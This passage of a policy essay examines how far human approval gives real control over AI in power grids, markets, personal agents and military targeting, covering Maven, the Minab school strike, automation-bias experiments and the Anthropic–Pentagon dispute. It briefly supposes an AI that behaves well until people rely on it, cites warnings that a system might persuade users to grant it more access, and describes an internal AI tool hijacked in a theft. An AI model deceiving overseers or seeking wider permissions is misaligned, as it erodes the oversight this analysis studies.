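A utility's managers may also have to answer for a disaster, whereas few generals face comparable consequences for a faulty weapon. The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 because of claims from wildfires its equipment had started, and the next year it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over one of the fires. A manager who remembers that will want good evidence before letting a new program switch power lines on and off.

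Caution does not explain all of the delay. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* for grid operators (Jones, Stewart et al., 2026) repeats a finding that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The figure covers many industries, so it is weak evidence about grids in particular. But if poor returns explain much of the delay, utilities may delegate more to AI as soon as it saves them money.

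Regulators have started to worry about reliance on AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their rules for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission cited a "growing dependency" and the danger of errors, cyberattacks and brittle software. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The uses known so far are modest, such as predicting power cuts and inspecting equipment, but utilities had already brought AI into everyday work when the commission ordered the inventory.

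CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI's decisions affect the grid. Operators need that understanding most in an emergency, when they are expected to take over.

### The 2010 flash crash

Computers gained much more control over financial markets than over power grids. By 2010, they made most trades in American shares, many within thousandths of a second, without a person approving each one.

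On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, after worries about Greece's debts had pushed prices down, an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows an index of large American companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within a short time, bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. If such trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would sell 3,600 a minute instead of 900, even though no new investors wanted to own them.

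| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The asset manager's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The futures fall about 5%, and many automated traders stop buying |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software stops trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones share index reaches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

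For a few minutes, American shares were worth about $1 trillion less. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m., including some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades but let less extreme ones stand, so an investor who had sold at half the usual price got nothing back.

Two American regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the crash. In 2015, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that day without meaning to complete them. He later pleaded guilty, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

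### Trading halts

The five-second stop seems to have helped because it gave buyers time to return. Regulators used the same idea in new rules. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market and prevent trades far outside the recent price. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the main share index stops the whole American market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. Another rule requires brokers to check automated orders before they reach an exchange.

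These halts let machines keep making individual trades within limits that people had chosen in advance, and gave people time to think when prices moved outside them. The market-wide halt worked as planned on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses left traders unsure what many investment funds were worth. Halts also can't protect a firm from its own software if prices stay within the limits. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

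Regulators could repair the market because they had authority over all the competitors. A halt stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by obeying it. Closing a market for fifteen minutes is also fairly safe, and exchanges keep detailed records of every order and can cancel bad trades.

Weapons share few of these features. No regulator can order two armies at war to pause at the same moment, and an army that pauses alone may lose. Nobody can undo a death, and armies keep their records secret. A commander could still program her own drones to stop attacking after, say, two reports that they had hit friendly troops. This limit would be useful, though an enemy who learned of it might send false reports. Armies could more easily copy trading halts in peacetime, or in a crisis that neither side wants to turn into war, than during a battle.

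Grid operators share a regulator too, but they can't pause the grid while they decide what to do, because that would cause a blackout. They need a way to keep it running without the AI.

### Rules for AI in infrastructure

That is a central demand of *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, pumps and breakers.

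The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop", since problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say that every process that uses AI should be able to return to older automation or manual control, and that operators should decide beforehand how bad the AI's results must be before they switch. They also recommend logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

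The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no standing connection back in. An AI that predicts transformer failures, for example, needs temperature readings but not access to the breaker. This safeguard doesn't depend on human vigilance. A tired operator who accepts every AI recommendation can still make mistakes, but the AI can't operate the equipment by itself.

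The guidance shows that security agencies recognise the danger and know how to reduce it. But it is voluntary, and companies can interpret "limit" in different ways. It also applies to AI agents and language models, which the agencies say companies typically use in business networks rather than in the layers closest to the machinery.

The European Union's AI Act, which will be binding, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Companies using the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These rules come close to requiring effective control, whereas the American rules on weapons require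 only "appropriate" human judgment.

The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. It will not cover many systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, so a company that installs AI early may avoid it. The act also exempts military AI.

### Access in practice

Most people who give AI access to something important are connecting an assistant to their email, not running a power station. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, without waiting for a request each time.

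Zuckerberg's figure counts sign-ups, and some of those people may have given Muse very little access. OpenAI's announcement shows how cheaply people can get such an agent, not how many will use one. Still, millions of people seem willing to give software some authority over their own affairs for convenience. Each of them risks little and can usually withdraw the permission in a minute. Nobody decides whether ten million such permissions are safe together, even if the same model runs all the agents.

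Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task, and warn that a future system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen permissions until AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if they malfunctioned or pursued the wrong goals. The argument is theoretical, and they give no probability for any particular disaster. But users of personal agents already face this kind of pressure, because an agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach.

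Access also makes an AI tool valuable to thieves. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attack began in June, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's computer. Binance's investigation found that they also used a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

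People hijacked Binance's AI tool; it did not act against the company on its own. Someone who controls a tool's instructions can use whatever access its owner has given it. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers might have found another way in without it. But Binance had every reason to guard its money and still gave an internal tool enough access to be useful to a thief.

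Binance could recover control afterwards. It rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). An exchange can freeze withdrawals while it does this, but a water company that discovered a similar intrusion would have to keep supplying water.

### The cost of withdrawing

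Workers have restored a power grid manually after hackers seized its control computers. In December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the old equipment still worked and they still knew how to use it.

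Keeping the ability to run a system manually costs money every year, but it is rarely needed. Suppose an electricity company could save $2 million a year by dismissing its substation crews. Each year it has a 1% chance of needing them, and without them a blackout would cost the company $50 million and its customers $1 billion. The company's own expected loss is $0.5 million a year, so it would save money by dismissing the crews. If it also counted its customers' losses, the expected loss would be $10.5 million a year, and it would keep them. A company can therefore give up manual control even when it understands the danger, because other people would bear most of the harm. Regulators can correct this by requiring manual drills or by making companies pay for more of the damage.

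Old equipment is also of little use without people who can run it. CISA and its partners recommend involving operators in daily decisions partly because this keeps them in practice for emergencies.

Another kind of dependence is on suppliers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and its committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The report compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress received a warning about Huawei in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment.

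*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs say this about deeply embedded foreign technology, and they think AI is following the same pattern, but they say replacing AI models "can take months of work". The companies they investigated, including Airbnb and DoorDash, don't run power grids, and a delivery company could probably survive a difficult few months while it changed its model.

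The chairs' more worrying point is that the models are hard to find. An engineer can see a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the company that buys the product may not know where the model came from. A government that decided to remove a dangerous model from its power stations and waterworks would first have to find out which of them were using it, so the chairs, like New York's regulators, recommend starting with an inventory.

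## When a person approves what the machine proposes

Governments that use AI to find targets usually point out that a person approves each strike. The restraint argument's fourth premise is that this approval gives people effective as well as formal control. Armed forces already use decision-support systems in war, so we can test this premise. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems. They think policymakers have paid little attention to the systems because of a mistaken assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact.

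### From sensor data to a strike

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imaginary targeting staff that uses such a system. The table goes through their example and adds what might get lost at each stage.

| Stage | What the software does | What the staff may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Merges satellite images, intercepted messages and social media posts | Reports held in another database |
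| Identifying | Labels sites and vehicles as possible targets | Other labels that fit almost as well |
| Ranking | Lists targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians | Anything below the cut-off |
| Proposing an attack | Matches each target with available aircraft and weapons | Discarded options, such as waiting for a better picture |
| Approval | Presents the file to an analyst, a military lawyer and a commander | Whatever the earlier stages left out |

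In the example, the target then prepares to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby. The system reports that the available weapon has a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of harm to civilians. The officers weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape.

The commander has a real choice to make, but depends on the software for the estimate of civilian casualties. If the software has labelled a clinic as a barracks, it may also count the patients as soldiers. The estimate would then be low when it should be high enough to make the commander hesitate.

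The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons to attack them in the 2026 war with Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the system also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

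People have more time to check fixed targets, such as military bases. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up a list of these targets over decades, according to Albergotti. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Before the Iran war, a unit of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit needed 20 people, while the 2003 cell had needed more than 2,000, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

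American forces struck 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war, or about 357 a day. Suppose 20 people reviewed them all, each working 12 hours a day. They would have 40 minutes of working time per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander's deputy each had to examine every file, they would split that time and have about 13 minutes each. A single commander who approved every target, working the same hours, would have two minutes for each. With 2,000 reviewers, there would be 67 hours of working time per target.

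These figures do not describe what happened in Iran. The number of reviewers isn't public, Central Command probably had many more than 20, and staff had examined many fixed targets before the war. But the first day was much busier than average. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Each of the 20 hypothetical reviewers would have had 14 minutes per target, and the single commander would have had 43 seconds.

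Software that prepares a file in ten minutes instead of three hours can give staff more effective control if they spend the saved time checking the evidence. They can also use that time to attack more targets. A former senior military official says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that commanders demand new targets about two weeks into any conflict, as they work through their original list. Kahn and colleagues consider systems like Maven a key reason the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets so quickly, so commanders seem to have used much of the saved time for more strikes.

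There is also little public evidence that the software has made strikes more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after that use began. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

### The school in Minab

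On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. A letter from US senators, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 deaths.

The error that led to the strike was in the US military's database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards when the war began. The school had once been part of a Guards compound, but satellite images show that by 2016 it had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report says the note never reached the people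 choosing targets.

Pentagon software had warned that information on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since even an internet search would have found the school. Later, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026),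 which summarises Bloomberg's findings, adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

Both accounts could be true. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven may then have passed it on in a form that made staff more confident in it. In neither account did the software order the attack. There is good evidence that the record was outdated, but the claims about Maven's influence depend on anonymous sources. In late October, the Pentagon still hadn't published its investigation.

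If the CNN and Bloomberg accounts are right, people at Minab could have kept effective control but gave it up to save time. That would be strong evidence against assuming that people will use the control they have. The commanders had the authority to refuse, a warning that their information was old, and a fixed target, so they could have asked for a new photograph. Human Rights Watch (2026) says American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike.

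Central Command has since tightened its procedures. Its staff, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. The new warnings will help only if commanders heed them, and commanders reportedly failed to heed warnings in February.

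### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources.

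Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the account of decisions being made within seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders bear more of the responsibility and the officers approving individual strikes bear less. But a commander's choices can also reduce those officers' control. Suppose a program scores people from 0 to 100 and a commander lowers the score needed for the target list from 90 to 70. That might add thousands of weaker cases at once, and an officer reviewing one of them may not know that it would have failed the old standard. Israel has not released records of how long officers spent on each target or how many they rejected, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

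### Experiments with enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested how people respond to advice from AI. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer.

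In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. They did so more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. People with about average knowledge and experience relied on it most, and those who knew more relied on it less. A little knowledge may therefore make people overconfident in AI.

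Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In practice, participants got only 2.65 out of five aircraft right on average, little better than guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well trained. The switching rate therefore measures how much advice influences people, but it doesn't measure how often the advice misleads them.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

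| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row gives higher figures because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' advantage remained after these adjustments, so their skill at recognising aircraft probably doesn't fully explain it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but they didn't test training directly. West Point may also attract people who are harder to sway.

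Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, they probably included cases where the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected advice.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser was extensively tested (8.5%, compared with 4.6%). That adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to its description. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but a supplier's exaggerated claims could mislead an officer in the same way.

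The experiment is still the best available evidence that future officers can resist bad advice from AI. It does not show how they would behave after ten hours on duty with a general demanding more targets. It also measured only one form of automation bias. Participants always had an aircraft to judge, so the experiment did not test whether people miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm.

### More accurate systems, less attentive people

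People tend to make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A reviewer who checks 50 targets a day will see about five errors a day if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every 20 working days if it is wrong once in 1,000 cases. After weeks of finding no errors, she may stop checking closely.

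It is partly reasonable for people to check software less as it improves, and better software can still save lives. Suppose one system is 90% accurate and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Among 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 are wrong and 200 of those get past the reviewers. A second system is 99% accurate, but reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 10% of its errors. Among 10,000 recommendations, it makes 100 errors and 90 get through, so it kills fewer people by mistake even though human approval has become almost a formality.

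That result depends on future errors resembling past ones. If an enemy learned to deceive the second system, or an AI with its own goals behaved well until people relied on it, the number of bad recommendations could rise suddenly while reviewers still caught only one in ten. The restraint argument depends on human approval working in this situation, but a long record of good performance would have made the reviewers less prepared for it.

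Language models may add to the problem because they give fluent explanations for their wrong answers. Defense One describes research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users' thinking.

### Patriot and Vincennes

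In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets, which shows the danger of trusting a machine too much. A British inquiry into the loss of one of the jets, a Tornado, found that some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of favouring automatic settings.

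In July 1988, the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The system's recordings also showed the plane climbing, although crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on the plane died.

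More human discretion might have saved the British airmen, but the crew of the Vincennes had discretion and used it to override correct information. Always giving people more freedom to overrule machines would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others.

Sometimes a person should keep out of the way. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Engineers have worked out in advance what a good launch looks like, and can test the computer on thousands of launches. But when a computer identifies targets, they can't anticipate every way that a school might resemble a military base.

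Both crews in the Gulf needed a quick way to check what they believed. The Patriot crew could have used information from outside the battery, and the Vincennes crew needed someone to notice that the recorded altitude contradicted what they were hearing. Such checks would have helped more than a general instruction to trust people or machines.

### Training, time and evidence

The West Point results make training look promising, but a short introductory course might turn cautious beginners into overconfident users, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with middling knowledge relied on AI most. Training also can't help an officer find a mistake if her screen doesn't show the evidence she needs.

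Armies could set a minimum time for each decision. Staff approving attacks on buildings could usually take much longer than the five seconds that ARI proposed for autonomous weapons. A minimum of 15 minutes would limit the 20 reviewers in the earlier example to 960 targets a day, so commanders could not keep increasing attacks by using faster software. But an officer who spends 15 minutes on a file may still miss an error if every paragraph repeats it.

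Independent evidence deals with that problem more directly. Before approving an attack on a fixed site, staff could be required to get a recent image and ask someone who hasn't seen the software's recommendation to interpret it. As with the separate radar check in nuclear early warning, the second source must not share the first one's mistakes. A new satellite photograph is little help if the same software interprets it and starts from the same outdated label.

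Such checks take time and might let a real target escape. Armies could require them for strikes on buildings but waive them for incoming missiles, where a delay could kill the crew. The exception would need narrow wording, because commanders could otherwise invoke it whenever they were in a hurry, as those who approved the Minab strike reportedly were.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every attack that involves AI recommendations, and to have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage. A named officer has a personal reason to question the recommendations, but if she lacks the time or evidence to check them, the rule may only determine who gets blamed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend keeping logs and records of the AI's reasoning. These would help investigators, though an AI's written explanation may leave out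 what determined its recommendation.

### How to tell whether approval is real

An army could easily use its logs to count how often staff reject the software's recommendations, but that rate alone is weak evidence of how well they catch errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and staff reject 50. They may have found every error, or they may have rejected targets at random and caught only two or three.

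Planting errors would be a better test. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. An army could add false targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks, during exercises or in a protected part of the live system where no strike could follow. If reviewers missed all of 30 planted errors, they would probably be catching fewer than 10% of errors, because reviewers who caught 10% would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

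| Evidence | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether they can tell bad recommendations from good ones | They may be more careful if they know about the test |
| Time spent on each target and sources opened | Whether they had a chance to examine the evidence | A file can stay open while nobody reads it |
| Share of recommendations rejected | Whether anyone disagrees | A low figure may only mean that the software is accurate |
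| What happened after each rejection | Whether a refusal stops the attack | Staff may put the same target back on the list later |
| Reviewers' judgements before they see the recommendation | How far the software changes their minds | Staff may have time for this only in training |

Good evidence of effective control would show reviewers catching most planted errors, even on the busiest days and after months of accurate recommendations. It would also show that their refusals stopped attacks. If the catch rate fell sharply as the number of targets rose, commanders would know how many targets their staff could review before approval became a formality.

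An army has good reason not to publish the results of such tests, because an enemy could learn which deceptions work. But it could show them to legislators or independent inspectors with security clearance. Without the tests, even commanders who promise human control may not know how much control they have.

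## Companies, soldiers, voters and lawmakers who can refuse

An officer who rejects a target stops one strike, but keeping AI out of a whole class of weapons takes refusal on a larger scale. A company can decline to sell its model, soldiers can disobey, voters can remove a government, and legislators can withhold money or pass a ban. These refusals work only if the people who want the weapon can't easily get around them. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how effective a supplier's refusal is.

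### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

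That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

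On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

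Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The war with Iran began the day after that, while Claude was still in use in the Maven targeting system. This use complied with Anthropic's limits as long as people approved the strikes, because the limits covered autonomous weapons and not software that recommends targets. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, those limits would not have prevented a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

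### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case against the company, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and said it wanted a role in operational decisions. By his account, its leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. The worry is reasonable if his account is right, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

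On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. She found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military was running it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in public. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

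The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other law. On 25 September, it upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one and found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

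On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

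Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons in part because nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. Two judges relied on the same unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon drop a supplier it distrusted.

### Who should set the limits

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, an officer might have to remember which model allowed which attack, and a company with worse judgement than Anthropic's could use the same power to obstruct a war that the public supported.

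Anthropic said it accepted the government's authority over military decisions and only wanted to limit what its own product did. A supplier that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else. But if Claude was much better than its competitors, as Hegseth's praise for its "exquisite capabilities" might suggest, Anthropic's refusal would have constrained the government whether or not the company wanted it to.

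The democratic argument is strongest where legislators have set limits. "All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard against handing control to AI if few laws cover autonomous weapons, because the officials who want the weapons then write most of the rules themselves.

### Other suppliers

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The company said the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so this clause adds little to the existing rules.

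OpenAI also limited the military to using its models through the cloud. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, OpenAI argued that autonomous weapons need AI running on the battlefield itself. This limit is more useful, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre. But a cloud model could still assign targets to drones that keep their links. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" a few days earlier.

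A company can reverse its refusal, as Google did. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, and Maven grew into the system that helped choose targets in Iran. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge. Two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That July, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)).

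Neither company's refusal is known to have stopped a weapon. Google's employees kept their company out of Project Maven for several years, but the project continued. Anthropic held to its limits under heavy pressure and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the Pentagon had not been publicly known to be using a frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

A supplier has more leverage when its product is hard to replace. In April, while the ban was still in dispute, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Few companies have a product that is so hard to replace. A small drone maker with one military customer would risk bankruptcy if it refused.

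Employees can also refuse when their employers don't. Some OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and so did retired senior officers. An AI company would struggle to replace a large group of its best researchers, so those researchers may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, at least until AI can do their work.

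### When soldiers disobey

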